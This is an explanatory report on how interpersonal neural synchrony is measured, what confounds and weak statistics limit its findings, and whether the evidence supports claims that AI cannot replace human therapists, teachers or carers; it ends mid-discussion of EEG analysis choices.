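# Does Evidence on Interpersonal Neural Synchrony Show That Humans Are Irreplaceable?

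## What is interpersonal neural synchrony, and how is it measured?

Interpersonal neural synchrony is a statistical relation over time between the brain activity of two or more people. Two people show it when activity in one brain rises and falls with activity in the other, or follows it at a steady delay, more closely than chance would produce. It is also called inter-brain synchrony or inter-brain coupling. A typical study observes a pair of people, called a dyad, such as a mother and child doing a puzzle or two strangers talking.

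Outside neuroscience, some therapists, educators and commentators take the finding as evidence that machines cannot replace human therapists, teachers, carers or friends. Their inference is based on a number calculated from two recordings, and that number can be high for several different reasons.

### From twins to linked scanners

The earliest known report is Duane and Behrendt's *Extrasensory electroencephalographic induction between identical twins* (1965), published in *Science*. They used electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, to look for the alpha rhythm, a wave of about ten cycles a second that strengthens when people close their eyes. They sat 15 pairs of identical twins in separate lighted rooms six metres apart. One twin closed their eyes, and the researchers looked for alpha in the other, whose eyes stayed open.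 They reported the effect in two pairs, judging the traces by eye.

Almost sixty years later, Özkurt (2024), in *Revisiting the earliest hyperscanning study*, digitised the four 30-second traces printed in the original article and ran a modern analysis on them. The twins' alpha rhythms were not significantly related, but those of a twin and an unrelated person were. Duane and Behrendt had printed that second pair as their example of no effect. The result is better explained by chance, since nearly every adult brain produces alpha, with eyes open or shut, and two rhythms of nearly the same speed can keep step by accident for half a minute. Özkurt instead takes it as a reason for larger studies of brain interaction at a distance.

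Hyperscanning means recording two or more brains at the same time, usually while the people interact. Montague, Berns and colleagues introduced the term in *Hyperscanning* (2002). They linked two functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) scanners over the internet and had three pairs of people play a bluffing game. One player saw a red or green screen and signalled a colour, truthfully or not. The other guessed whether the signal was truthful, and the winner got a squirt of fruit juice. Montague and colleagues argued that scanning one player at a time would miss much of the exchange, because two people can be guessing each other's thoughts without doing anything visible.

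Each round of the game lasted 25 seconds, and Montague and colleagues looked for and found matching activity in the two players' brains at 0.04 cycles per second, or one cycle per round. But the timing of the game could have produced this match regardless of any interaction between the players. They called the experiment preliminary, and the field still faces this problem.

fMRI also limits social interaction, because participants lie still in a noisy tube, in separate rooms, and communicate through a computer. Researchers therefore moved to EEG caps and functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS), which people can wear while sitting face to face. EEG caps have since been used in school classrooms. fNIRS uses light sensors on the head to track blood oxygen. *Quantification of inter-brain coupling* (Hakim, De Felice and colleagues, 2023) found 215 hyperscanning studies published up to the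 end of 2022. Of these, 119 used fNIRS, 71 used EEG and only 23 used fMRI. The remaining two used magnetoencephalography, the magnetic counterpart of EEG.

### What the instruments record

EEG measures the voltage produced when large numbers of neurons receive signals together. Their small currents add up to something an electrode can detect through the skull within milliseconds. Because the head conducts electricity, EEG gives only a blurred picture of where the activity came from, and Hakim and colleagues put its spatial precision at between 5 and 15 centimetres. Movements of the eyes, face and jaw also produce electrical signals much larger than the brain's, which makes it harder to study people while they talk and smile.

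The other common instruments measure blood oxygen rather than voltage. Active brain tissue draws in oxygen-rich blood over several seconds, and fNIRS detects the change by shining near-infrared light into the head and measuring the light that returns about three centimetres away. The light reaches about 1.5 centimetres below the scalp, so fNIRS covers only the outer cortex. It tolerates movement fairly well, but the light also passes through skin and other tissue, whose blood supply varies with heartbeat, breathing and slow swings in blood pressure, and these changes affect the signal. fMRI tracks the same blood response through its magnetic effects. It can locate activity anywhere in the brain to within about three millimetres, but a typical scanner takes one image every two seconds.

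EEG and fNIRS studies that report "synchrony" are therefore describing different events. In EEG studies the word usually means brain waves that match over fractions of a second, while in fNIRS studies it means blood oxygen levels that rise and fall together over tens of seconds. *Rhythms of interaction* (Hamilton, Southgate and colleagues, 2026) points out that relatively few studies cover the range from about 300 milliseconds to 5 seconds. Much of what people do together, such as saying a sentence, nodding or returning a smile, happens in that range.

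### Turning two recordings into one score

Hakim and colleagues counted 27 methods for computing synchrony, and a study's result can depend on which one it uses. Three of them produced most of the evidence relevant to this report.

The **phase-locking value** is the usual choice for EEG. Phase is the position of a wave within its cycle, expressed as an angle: 0° at the peak, 180° at the trough. At each moment the analyst subtracts one person's phase from the other's and draws the difference as an arrow of length 1 pointing in that direction. Averaging all the arrows gives a single arrow, and its length is the score:

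$$\text{PLV} = \left|\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} e^{\,i(\phi_n-\psi_n)}\right|$$

Here $\phi_n$ and $\psi_n$ are the two people's phases at moment $n$, and the exponential represents the difference between them as an arrow pointing at that angle. If the differences are 10°, 20°, 30° and 40°, the arrows point in nearly the same direction and the score is 0.98. If they are 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, the arrows cancel and the score is 0. A constant difference counts as perfect locking, so two people whose waves are always exactly opposite score 1.

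The score also tends to be above zero even when the arrows point in random directions. The average of ten such arrows has a length of about 0.28, and the average of a hundred has a length of about 0.09. Since one EEG reading closely resembles the next, even a long recording may contain few independent arrows. Burgess (2013), in *On the interpretation of synchronization in EEG hyperscanning studies*, tested the most widely used EEG measures on simulated signals and found that all of them detected connections where none existed.

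Most fNIRS studies, 89 of the 119 that Hakim and colleagues reviewed, use **wavelet coherence**. A wavelet is a short ripple that swells and fades. The analyst slides ripples of different widths along each recording and notes, for every moment and every speed of fluctuation, how strongly the signal resembles the ripple and at what phase. Call these values $W_x$ for one person and $W_y$ for the other. Coherence is then

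$$R^2 = \frac{\left|\langle W_x W_y^{*}\rangle\right|^2}{\langle |W_x|^2\rangle\,\langle |W_y|^2\rangle}$$

The angle brackets stand for an average over neighbouring moments and speeds, and the star marks the step that turns two phases into a phase difference. The result is much like a squared correlation, running from 0 to 1, but it has a separate value for each moment and speed. Researchers normally reduce this map of values to a single number by averaging over the task and a band of speeds they think relevant.

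*A Guide to Parent-Child fNIRS Hyperscanning Data Processing and Analysis* (Nguyen, Hoehl and Vrtička, 2021) uses a frequency band of fluctuations that take between 10 and 50 seconds. This band excludes heartbeat and breathing but includes slow blood-pressure waves, which Hakim and colleagues place at around 0.09 cycles per second, or one every 11 seconds. Each phase of the task in the guide lasts 120 seconds, enough for twelve of the fastest fluctuations in the band but fewer than three of the slowest.

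**Inter-subject correlation** is the simplest of the three. The analyst rescales each person's recording to have an average of zero and a standard deviation of one, multiplies the two recordings together moment by moment, and averages:

$$r = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} z_x(n)\,z_y(n)$$

This is an ordinary correlation, from −1 to 1. Researchers mostly apply it to people who watched the same film or heard the same story, often alone and on different days. In one EEG experiment that Hamilton and colleagues describe, over a hundred young adults watched educational videos alone, without interacting with anyone. Their brain responses correlated, and the correlation was related to how much they learned.

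### How two signals come to match

Hamilton and colleagues separate three ways in which two people's activity can become related.

The partners may adjust to each other. Fireflies, for example, each flash to their own beat but shift their timing slightly towards their neighbours' until the whole group flashes together. Two adults in adjacent rocking chairs who can see each other also drift into a common rhythm, even when their chairs naturally rock at different speeds. In physics, only this mutual adjustment between independent oscillators counts as true synchronisation.

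Neural synchrony can also arise when both people follow the same external stimulus, such as a film, a drumbeat or a lecture. This is called entrainment, and it can happen without either person influencing the other or knowing that the other exists.

People may also take turns, as in conversation or noughts and crosses, where each person responds to what the other has just done. This doesn't require a shared rhythm.

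All three can produce the same score. Two drummers might keep time by listening to each other, while two others in separate rooms hear the same metronome. In both pairs, activity in the parts of the brain that control the hands could reach a phase-locking value close to 1. Two friends might also talk in alternating ten-second turns, so that regions that work harder during speech are busy in one friend while they are quiet in the other. That makes a 20-second cycle with the two brains in opposite phase, well inside the band that fNIRS researchers examine. The phase-locking value and coherence would again be near 1, but the inter-subject correlation would be close to −1. Hamilton and colleagues therefore keep the term "true synchronisation" for the few cases where researchers have identified the mechanism, usually with a computational model, and otherwise use "measured synchrony".

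The speed at which people match each other partly indicates how they do it. A person needs at least 120 milliseconds to adjust a movement already under way in response to something they see, and around 600 milliseconds to respond unprepared to something new. People who match each other faster than that must be anticipating either each other or a regular beat, not simply reacting. The mutual prediction hypothesis holds that each person's brain represents both their own actions and those they expect from their partner, so that one event shows up in both brains. Hamilton and colleagues cite recordings from pairs of mice that illustrate this. Some cortical neurons responded to the animal's own behaviour and others to its partner's, and the combined activity of the two groups in one mouse closely tracked the combined activity in the other.

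At slower speeds, timing is a weaker clue to what causes synchrony. Over ten seconds or more, two people have time to react to each other, take turns, or respond alike to a room getting warmer or a task getting dull. Most fNIRS hyperscanning studies look at these speeds, so the largest body of evidence on synchrony comes from the range where timing alone rules out the fewest explanations. Hamilton and colleagues add that nobody has yet systematically tested whether different speeds reflect different mechanisms.

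### What surrogate pairs can and cannot remove

Synchrony scores rarely fall to zero, so researchers need to know how high they are between people who never interacted. The standard method is to match such people afterwards in the data, as surrogate pairs. *Generation WhatsApp*, which compared face-to-face talk with texting in 65 mothers and their adolescent children, shows the usual procedure. The researchers paired each mother with the 64 adolescents who were not hers, which made 4,160 surrogate pairs, and averaged each mother's 64 scores to get her baseline.

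In an invented example, 20 dyads each spend five minutes on puzzles while fNIRS sensors record the same patch of cortex in both people. The mean coherence of the real dyads is 0.36. Pairing each first member with the second members of the other 19 dyads gives 380 surrogate pairs, with a mean of 0.31. If the gap between a dyad's own score and its surrogate baseline has a standard deviation of 0.08 across dyads, the standard error of the average gap is 0.08 divided by the square root of 20, or about 0.018. The observed gap of 0.05 is then 2.8 standard errors from zero. A gap at least that large would occur about one time in a hundred if real and surrogate pairs did not differ.

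The result is statistically respectable but small. Strangers who never met already score 0.31, so that baseline accounts for most of the partners' score of 0.36. The average also hides a lot of variation. With these figures, roughly five of the twenty real dyads would match less well than their own surrogates.

In practice, random pairs can show about as much coherence as real ones. The guide by Nguyen and colleagues includes a demonstration on 20 mothers and their five- to six-year-old children, who either built shapes from wooden blocks together or worked separately with a barrier between them. During cooperation, coherence was about 0.322 for the real pairs and 0.319 for random ones (converted from the statistical model's log-odds scale), a difference well within chance. When mother and child worked apart, the real pairs had slightly lower coherence than the random ones. Nguyen and colleagues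 drew this sample from a larger study purely to illustrate the method, so it is weak evidence about mothers and children in general.

The extra 0.05 in the invented example is what remains after subtracting the surrogate score. The subtraction removes coincidental alignment, since any two slow signals tend to line up for a while over a few minutes. It also removes similarities caused by the task. All 40 people started on the same instruction, rested at the same intervals and grew tired of puzzles at much the same rate, so the surrogate pairs share these similarities too.

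Anything that only the real partners shared does not cancel. Suppose one dyad finishes its first puzzle after 40 seconds and another takes 70. When the faster dyad finishes, both members sit back, breathe out and reach for the next puzzle, and their blood-oxygen signals dip and climb together. If one of them is paired with someone from the slower dyad, the dips no longer line up. A door slamming during one session, a joke that made both partners laugh, or a moment of breathing in step would also align the signals of the real partners only. *Reciprocity and alignment*, a paper on how to quantify coupling, lists other possible sources, including electrical noise, room temperature, lighting, and the muscle activity of smiling, which can be mistaken for brain activity. Mutual adjustment between the two brains may have contributed to the 0.05, but any of these could account for some or all of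 it.

Some researchers build the baseline differently, by scrambling one partner's signal. St. Clair, Contini and colleagues (2025) randomised its phase in *Analytical pipeline optimisation in developmental fNIRS hyperscanning data*, and Özkurt's test of the twin recordings shuffled one signal in one-second pieces. Scrambling is a weaker control here because it also destroys the timing of the task, so a real dyad can show more synchrony than a scrambled one merely because both members heard the same instruction at the same moment.

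The most careful designs match the surrogates to the real pairs on everything except the meeting itself. In *Having a chat and then watching a movie*, an fNIRS study of people who watched short videos together, the researchers formed 198 surrogate pairs by combining only participants who had seen the same videos in the same order. Subtracting the surrogate pairs' scores from the real pairs' scores therefore removes the effect of the videos. No such match exists for a free conversation, because each one is different and only the two people having it heard it.

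## Who argues from synchrony to irreplaceable humans, and what must be true for the argument to work?

The irreplaceability argument, which infers from synchrony that humans are irreplaceable, comes mostly from therapists and child-development researchers, usually in columns and commentaries for the public. Most use "synchrony" to mean biobehavioural synchrony, psychologists' term for two people's behaviour, heart rhythms, hormones and brain activity moving together. They rarely mean brain activity alone. Therapists also speak of co-regulation, in which one person's calm presence helps another to settle.

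### Writers who rest the case on synchrony

Sarah Greenberg, a therapist who works in technology, gives the clearest popular version of the argument in *What 70 Years of Research Tells Us AI Can't Replace*, a column for *Psychology Today*. She draws on the neuroscientist Ruth Feldman, who reports that mothers and infants align their heart rhythms, brain oscillations and release of oxytocin, a hormone involved in bonding, when they interact face to face. Greenberg also cites a 2022 study in which people showed less inter-brain synchrony when communicating through technology than in person. She concludes that human social life "runs on biological signals no algorithm can generate" and that young children should not have AI that imitates relationships.

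The 2022 study supports less than Greenberg needs, because both partners were human in every condition. It is evidence about whether partners need to be in the same room, not whether they need to be human. If lower synchrony counts against talking to a chatbot, it also counts against talking to a relative on a video call.

Greenberg's other evidence comes from the 1950s, when Harry Harlow gave infant rhesus monkeys two artificial mothers, one of bare wire and one covered in cloth. The infants clung to the cloth mother for 17 to 18 hours a day, even when only the wire one gave milk. They grew up unable to socialise, and many later neglected or abused their own young. Greenberg sees companion AI as a cloth mother, which comforts a child without helping it develop. But Harlow's monkeys had no living mother, so they are weak evidence about a child who has both parents and a talking toy, unless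 the toy replaces much of the child's time with its parents. A cloth mother also can't carry, groom or discipline an infant, so the experiment doesn't show that a lack of synchrony caused the harm.

Developmental neuroscientists Rachel Romeo and Ellen Roche make a similar case in an opinion piece, which their university summarises in *We Don't Let Babies Play With Electricity*. They write that caregivers and young children "sync up on every level", including brain activity, and that an AI model "will never be able to provide" presence. In a longer, more careful commentary with three colleagues, *Policy guardrails needed as babies around the world begin to interact with AI* (Roche, Hirsh-Pasek and colleagues, 2025), they argue that babies learn from the slightly irregular timing of real people and may adapt badly to a machine that always responds on cue. They also admit that "we simply do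 not know" how such exchanges will shape children's brains. Their timing argument is about how companies build AI toys now, and a company could make the timing less regular.

One of those colleagues, the surgeon Dana Suskind, has made stronger and weaker versions of the claim. In *A Smarter Way to Think About AI and Kids* she writes that loving back-and-forth conversation activates neural circuits that "no algorithm, however sophisticated, can replicate". Elsewhere she says only that she suspects something essential would be missing even from a perfect imitation. According to Michigan Public's *The Trojan Teddy Bear* (2026), she thinks AI is no match for human caregivers but can open young children's "social gate", which earlier technologies could not do. The phrase refers to the way smiles, eye contact and conversational turns prepare a child to learn. If a machine can open that gate, at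 least some social learning does not depend on a human partner, and the disagreement is about how much does.

Therapists often make the claim in absolute terms. The CPTSD Foundation's *A Trauma-Informed Perspective on the Limits of Artificial Intelligence in Mental Health* (2025) holds that people cannot fully recover from relational trauma, lasting harm caused by other people, without "a real nervous system meeting yours". Momentous Institute's *Understanding the Difference Between Human Co-Regulation and Chatbot Validation* makes the smaller claim that when one person calms another, their nervous systems are "literally syncing up", and that a chatbot can't replicate this physical reaction.

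Other therapists start with the body, but their arguments depend on AI's lack of feeling or consciousness. Atar, in *Why AI can never replace human therapists*, cites the psychologist Allan Schore's idea that people regulate each other through unconscious communication between their right hemispheres, but rests his conclusion on AI's lack of emotional experience. In Counselling Directory's *Why AI will never replace therapists*, the counsellor Carly Weston appeals to mirror neurons, cells that fire both when a person acts and when they watch someone else act. She accepts therapy by video because expression, tone and timing still come through, and one EEG study described in *The Self and Its Intersubjective Synchrony in Psychotherapy* found similar synchrony in person and by video. But an animated machine could also supply expression, tone and timing. The other qualities Weston lists are conscious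 awareness and the ability to care, which synchrony scores don't measure.

### Yirmiya and Fonagy's version

The most developed scholarly version of the argument is *Mentalizing Without a Mind* (2025), by Yirmiya and Fonagy, psychologists at University College London. They explain how synchrony could lead to healing. Many people who come to therapy after damaging relationships distrust what others tell them. A good therapist notices and responds to small physical cues, such as tense muscles or a change of voice. The two people's bodies and behaviour become coordinated, and the client feels understood and safe. This builds what they call epistemic trust, a willingness to accept what another person says as reliable. The client can then learn from the therapist, and later from other people.

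As evidence that people are sensitive to such cues, they cite research on mothers who had a stressful experience before interacting with their infants. Trained observers saw no difference between these mothers and unstressed ones, yet the infants of the stressed mothers were more upset. The infants evidently responded to something the observers missed, but the result doesn't show that it was synchrony.

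Unlike most of the popular writers, Yirmiya and Fonagy accept that machines might become very good at matching people. Current systems can't read the necessary cues, but systems with the right sensors could become better than therapists at detecting rapid changes in the body. They therefore distinguish "technological alignment" from "genuine therapeutic synchrony", which includes making mistakes and repairing them. A therapist who misreads a client can notice, admit it and repair the relationship, and many clinicians think this repair is a main cause of change. Yirmiya and Fonagy see an AI's misreading as a malfunction, not as one mind failing to understand another. A chatbot that always moves towards the user's view also leaves nothing to repair.

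The complaint about constant agreement applies to a design choice, since a developer could build a system that disagrees, makes mistakes and apologises for them. Yirmiya and Fonagy would reply that no one is behind the apology, but that argument depends on the presence of a mind rather than on synchrony. The studies they review are mixed on whether clients need that mind. People rated the same response as more attuned when they thought a human had written it. In another study, independent raters found AI responses more compassionate than those of trained crisis-line staff, whether or not they knew which were which. Yirmiya and Fonagy conclude that AI should complement the "irreplaceable relational core" of psychotherapy.

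### Empathy, attachment and trust

Many prominent advocates of limits on AI companions barely use synchrony. Mitchell Prinstein, chief of psychology at the American Psychological Association, told a US Senate subcommittee in September 2025 that early brain growth depends on subtle responses from caregivers that chatbots cannot adequately mimic "at the current time", which limits his claim to present technology (Prinstein, 2025, *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots*). For teenagers, he argues that minor conflicts teach empathy and compromise, that chatbots offer constant agreement instead, and that an hour with a chatbot is an hour away from other people.

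The MIT sociologist Sherry Turkle and the paediatrician Jenny Radesky endorse *AI Toys are NOT Safe for Kids* (2025), an advisory from the children's advocacy group Fairplay. The advisory states that only caregivers and other trusted adults can give children attunement. It also objects that young children trust whatever calls itself a friend, and that the toys collect intimate data and crowd out imaginative play. In the *Open Letter to Protect Kids from AI Companions*, more than 1,000 mental health professionals warn that "AI is hacking attachment", the bond through which children learn empathy and emotional control. These concerns would remain even if researchers found that synchrony had no effect.

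Scholars and educators also defend human roles without appealing to synchrony. In *Beyond the black box* (2025), Aner Govrin argues that the unconscious ignores ordinary logic and can, for example, treat a father and son as each other's fathers, while algorithms have to keep "father of" and "son of" apart. He adds that a therapist's bodily presence holds a patient emotionally in a way software cannot. Even if Govrin is right that software has no unconscious, a patient might still benefit from talking to it.

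In education, the neuroscientist Michael Jacob tells Breathe for Change, in *AI Predicts What’s Probable. Educators Imagine What’s Possible* (2026), that good teachers improvise and that AI has no "skin in the game". Jared Cooney Horvath, a neuroscientist and former teacher, told TecScience that "you will always learn more from the person you like" than from a perfect system. Horvath's claim could easily be tested without a brain scanner, by comparing how much students learn from a teacher they like and from a good program. In *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, relationship scientists similarly assess chatbots against the functions that relationships serve. They find that chatbots can produce feelings of connection but cannot, at their current level, serve every function.

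### Synchrony as one ingredient

Researchers who measure synchrony in therapy tend to claim less for it. In *A Meeting of Brains*, Sened and Shamay-Tsoory (2025) describe it as one way therapist and client build a relationship, and make no claim about AI. In a standard account of learning, two brain areas that are repeatedly active in close succession become more strongly connected, and they propose that something similar happens between people. For example, a client with a history of abuse may not know what to make of a therapist's smile. After many sessions in which the smile goes with real warmth, the client's brain responds to it readily, and the client may begin to read other people's smiles better too.

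Their evidence is preliminary. In a small group of clients with test anxiety, synchrony rose over six sessions as symptoms fell. They saw a similar pattern in early results from 21 clients who had 16 sessions of therapy for depression, which they call the largest study of its kind. Synchrony and symptoms can both change during treatment without either causing the other, and a sample of 21 is too small to settle whether one does.

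Other researchers are even more cautious. Edgar Coons, a psychologist at New York University, commented on a classroom study in Lucas (2023), *Brain wave synchronization enhances classroom learning, NYU study finds*. He said that brain waves are "good indicators" but do not themselves produce the learning. The study protocol *An individual-specific understanding of how synchrony becomes curative* reports positive, null and negative associations between synchrony and good outcomes, and rejects the assumption that more synchrony is always better. Learning and the Brain's *Should Teachers Be Excited about "Neural Synchrony"?* warns teachers that people too readily believe advice that mentions the brain.

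### The argument in five premises

To get from synchrony to irreplaceable humans, all of the following have to be true:

1. Interaction reliably produces synchrony.
2. The interaction causes it, and not something that both people happen to see, hear or do.
3. It needs a human partner, and perhaps one in the same room.
4. Synchrony produces the benefit that matters, such as learning, healing or attachment.
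5. No other route gives the same benefit.

If a machine cannot take part in synchrony, and nothing else gives the same benefit, then a machine cannot fully provide that benefit. The remaining premises are needed to show that a human can. Most of the writers above concentrate on showing that people synchronise and that good outcomes accompany synchrony. They seldom argue that nothing else gives the same benefit, although the conclusion depends on it. The CPTSD Foundation's statement about nervous systems is this premise applied to trauma.

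The definition of inter-brain synchrony can also make the need for a human partner look better supported than it is. Inter-brain synchrony is a relation between brains, so a chatbot, which has no brain, cannot have it. This does not show whether learning or healing depends on synchrony. Someone who relies on the definition still has to explain why the benefit needs a second brain, when a voice or face that the first brain can follow might be enough.

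All five premises must also be about the same kind of synchrony in the same kind of relationship. Evidence that mothers' and infants' heart rhythms synchronize can't support a claim about synchrony in blood-oxygen signals between adults and their therapists.

Suppose that a school is choosing between a human reading tutor and a software tutor for a seven-year-old called Maya. Someone argues for the human because Maya's brain will synchronise with the tutor's. Any one of these discoveries would defeat that argument:

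- Synchrony turns up in some sessions and not in others, whatever the tutor does. The school can't count on the human to provide it.
- Maya and the tutor synchronise because they are looking at the same page and hearing the same story. The software can show her the page and read her the story.
- Maya's brain follows the software's voice as closely as it follows the tutor's, and she learns as much. There is already a hint that this could happen, since *Scaffolding Human and AI Instruction* found that a short chat before a video lecture improved both learning and neural alignment, whether a person or an AI led it.
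- Synchrony rises when Maya pays attention, and it is the attention that teaches her to read. Anything that holds her attention will then do.
- Instant correction from the software brings her to the same reading level with no synchrony at all.

The human tutor might still be the better choice in each case, but for another reason, such as Maya liking her or noticing that she cares.

Suppose all five premises hold, and children with a human tutor gain 12 points on a reading test while children with software gain 8. The tutor costs £600 per child and the software £40, so each point gained costs £50 with the tutor and £5 with the software. The tutor is better at teaching reading, but a school that can afford tutoring for only ten of sixty children may well give the other fifty the software. The premises also concern only the benefit that synchrony produces, so they don't rule out using software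 for marking or spelling practice.

Greenberg's own column contains a real case of this kind. She welcomes a randomised trial in which a therapy chatbot significantly reduced symptoms of depression and anxiety, and she values AI for reaching people who would otherwise have no care. Even if a human therapist would help those people more, their alternative to the chatbot is no treatment.

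## Does synchrony appear reliably when people interact?

Much of the evidence for the first premise, that interaction reliably produces synchrony, comes from variations on one simple computer game.

### The button-press game

Xu Cui and colleagues at Stanford University published the game in 2012, when fNIRS hyperscanning was still rare. *A new methodical approach in neuroscience*, a review of the method, lists only seven papers up to the spring of 2013. Two people sit side by side at a computer, each with a key to press and a patch of light sensors over the forehead. A round goes like this:

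1. A grey circle appears on the screen for a moment, and the players can't tell exactly how long it will last.
2. A green signal replaces it, and both players press their keys.
3. If the two presses fall close enough together, both players win a point. Otherwise both lose one. The permitted gap depends on the players' own reaction times, so quick pairs have to match each other more tightly.
4. The screen shows the result and who pressed first, so each player can adjust in the next round.

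The competitive version looks the same, but the faster player wins a point and the slower one loses it.

Cui and colleagues recorded 22 channels from each person, each covering the tissue between one light source and one detector. They calculated wavelet coherence between the partners for fluctuations lasting 3.2 to 12.8 seconds, a range that includes the length of a round. According to the review *Interpersonal Coordination*, coherence in the superior frontal cortex, near the top of the forehead, rose when the players cooperated but not when they competed.

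The competitive version is a good control because it has the same display, pace and finger movements as the cooperative one. The rhythm of the game alone therefore cannot explain the difference, although it could in Montague and colleagues' bluffing game. But competing is also a way of interacting, so if rivals show no synchrony, the premise has to be narrowed from "interaction produces synchrony" to "cooperation produces synchrony". The result for rivals is also uncertain, because another of the seven early papers, which used a different measure and examined a different part of the brain, reported a higher correlation between competing players.

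The original experiment had only 11 pairs, eight of them a man and a woman. Cui's group then repeated the game with 111 pairs. *Sex differences in neural and behavioral signatures of cooperation* (Baker, Liu and colleagues, 2016) reports coherence in the right temporal cortex in pairs of women and in the right inferior prefrontal cortex in pairs of men. Mixed pairs, which made up most of the original sample, showed no significant coherence. By contrast, *Interpersonal Coordination* reports that Cheng and colleagues (2015), using the same task, found coherence in several frontal regions in mixed pairs and none in same-sex pairs.

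In *Cooperation in lovers*, Pan, Cheng and colleagues tested only mixed-sex pairs of lovers, friends or strangers. The lovers cooperated best and showed increased synchrony in the right superior frontal cortex, close to the original finding.

Each of these teams found coherence in some kind of pair, but they disagree about which pairs and which part of the brain. Some of the disagreement may not be real, since an effect can be equally large in two groups but reach significance in only one. But a team that tests several kinds of pair at dozens of channels has many chances to find something. A prediction that coherence will rise somewhere is much easier to confirm than a prediction that it will rise in the superior frontal cortex of cooperating strangers.

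Versions for children and parents have had slightly more positive results. St. Clair and colleagues summarise three. Parents playing with 5- to 9-year-olds showed more coherence when cooperating than when competing, and so did a sample aged 8 to 18. With 8- to 12-year-olds, coherence was higher when parent and child cooperated than when they played independently, but the difference was not significant in any single brain region after the researchers corrected for the number of regions tested.

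### What happens when researchers pool the studies

*Cooperative Behavior Evokes Interbrain Synchrony in the Prefrontal and Temporoparietal Cortex* (Czeszumski, Liang and colleagues, 2022) is the first meta-analysis of fNIRS hyperscanning studies of cooperation. It combines the results of 13 studies into one estimate. The studies were published between 2016 and 2021 and had 890 participants in total, and nine of them come from China. The tasks included Jenga, singing, drawing and mathematics lessons. All 13 studies reported more synchrony in the prefrontal cortex during cooperation, and four also reported it in temporal or parietal areas.

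Czeszumski and colleagues found a very large pooled effect, with a Hedges' *g* of 1.98 (95% confidence interval 1.47 to 2.49). Hedges' *g* expresses the gap between two conditions in standard deviations and corrects for small samples. A gap of two standard deviations is about as large as the average height difference between men and women, and it would put the average cooperating pair above roughly 98% of comparison pairs. Effects of that size are rare in psychology, and there are several reasons to doubt this one.

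Czeszumski and colleagues found a possible sign of publication bias in their own analysis. If journals prefer positive results, small studies get published mainly when they happen to find large effects, so the published small studies show larger effects than the big ones. Egger's test, which checks for that pattern, gave a very strong result (z = 7.22). The researchers then applied a correction called trim and fill, which estimates how many studies with weaker results are missing, adds them in and recalculates. The estimate stayed at 1.98. This provides limited reassurance, because trim and fill works poorly when studies differ greatly from one another, and 98.6% of the variation between these studies was beyond what sampling error would produce. The estimated spread implies that the true effect in a similar study could lie anywhere from slightly below zero to above four.

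It is also a little suspicious that all 13 studies found an effect. When researchers plan a sample, they usually aim for an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. If each study had that chance, all 13 would succeed only about one time in eighteen.

The way Czeszumski and colleagues chose results probably raised the figure further. When a study reported several channels in a region, they took the most central one. But researchers tend to report the channels that reached significance, and selecting channels because they showed a large effect makes the effect look bigger than it is.

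Only four of the 13 studies compared cooperation with people working alone or apart. Others compared cooperation with competition, lovers with strangers, or more cooperative pairs with less cooperative ones. People interacted in both conditions of those studies, so a positive result shows that synchrony varies with the kind of interaction, but not that interaction produces more synchrony than no interaction.

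There is no comparable pooled effect for fMRI. *Together we sync* (Berni, Sacheli and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 28 fMRI hyperscanning studies with 1,502 participants to find where in the brain synchrony appeared. It grouped the reported locations by distance, a method that ignores each study's size and the strength of its effect.

Berni and colleagues had six studies of the synchrony that remains after researchers remove the responses a task evokes. One cluster met their criteria, in the right temporo-parietal junction, a region above and behind the ear that is active when people think about other people's thoughts. It contained three points from three studies, two of which had analysed only regions chosen beforehand. One of those two had looked only at the right temporo-parietal junction. For synchrony tied to the task itself, Berni and colleagues found 27 clusters spread across the brain.

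They also checked whether each experiment gave people a real chance to interact. They looked for four features:

- the partners respond to each other live;
- information passes in both directions;
- neither partner can fully predict how the exchange will go;
- nobody could repeat the same exchange in another session.

All 28 studies had live responses and two-way information, but only seven had all four features. In a typical study that lacked at least one, one person repeatedly looked at one of several targets and the other followed their gaze. Five of the seven used money games about trust, in which players saw little of each other beyond their choices. In another, people invented a code for moving tokens on a board. In the last, 35 parent-teenager pairs discussed their most frequent arguments. Of the seven, only this study resembles the conversations in a therapist's room or a family home.

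### How many ways there are to analyse one recording

When researchers have many defensible ways to analyse the same data, their choices can decide the result. This is a serious problem for synchrony research because the possible analyses multiply quickly.

If each person in a pair has 16 channels, comparing only the matching positions on the two heads gives 16 scores, while comparing every position on one head with every position on the other gives 256. fNIRS also measures two signals at each position, from haemoglobin that carries oxygen and from haemoglobin that doesn't, which doubles the total to 512. Researchers usually call a result significant if chance alone would produce it less than 5% of the time, so 512 tests on pure noise would give about 26 significant results. Statistical corrections can deal with this if researchers apply them to every test they ran.

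The choice of frequency band also matters. Cui's band ran from 3.2 to 12.8 seconds, and the parent-child guide by Nguyen and colleagues uses 10 to 50 seconds, so the two barely overlap. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Task Performance and Partnership on Interpersonal Brain Synchrony*, used a band from 6.9 to 7.3 seconds because it was more sensitive to their task. If they chose that band using the same recordings, their results in it will look stronger than they should.

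In an experiment fairly typical of the field, Zhou and colleagues had 31 pairs work on two jigsaw puzzles on a tablet. One had 35 pieces and no time limit, and the other had 140 pieces and a five-minute limit that no pair met. Coherence was higher for the solvable puzzle at four of 26 channels, with p-values between 0.005 and 0.037. With 26 tests, chance alone would produce one or two results below 0.05, and none of the four would pass the strictest common correction, which requires a p-value below 0.002. Zhou and colleagues found no difference between pairs who knew each other and pairs who didn't. At some channels, closer friends showed less synchrony, which is hard to reconcile with Pan and colleagues' results for lovers.

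The choice of measure can also turn a null result into a positive one. In *Cross-recurrence quantification analysis captures inter-brain coupling during naturalistic negotiation* (2026), 101 pairs of students agreed how to divide an imaginary $100 million among five programmes against the Zika virus. Inter-subject correlation and wavelet coherence were unrelated to how the negotiations went, but a measure new to this kind of research was related. It detects moments when one brain returns to a state that the other passed through up to 20 seconds earlier or later. Partners liked each other more and reported more cooperation when neither brain consistently led the other.

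The older measures may well miss the delayed back-and-forth of real conversation. But the researchers highlighted three features of the new measure and had eight outcomes, which gives 24 possible links for each brain region. Analysing another sample in exactly the same way would show whether these links are real.

EEG studies have a similar problem. Zimmermann, Schultz-Nielsen and colleagues (2024), in *Arbitrary methodological decisions skew inter-brain synchronization estimates in hyperscanning-EEG studies*, tested choices that researchers usually make by habit. They used simulated signals and recordings from 18 pairs of people who either moved their hands in time with each other or moved separately without seeing each other.

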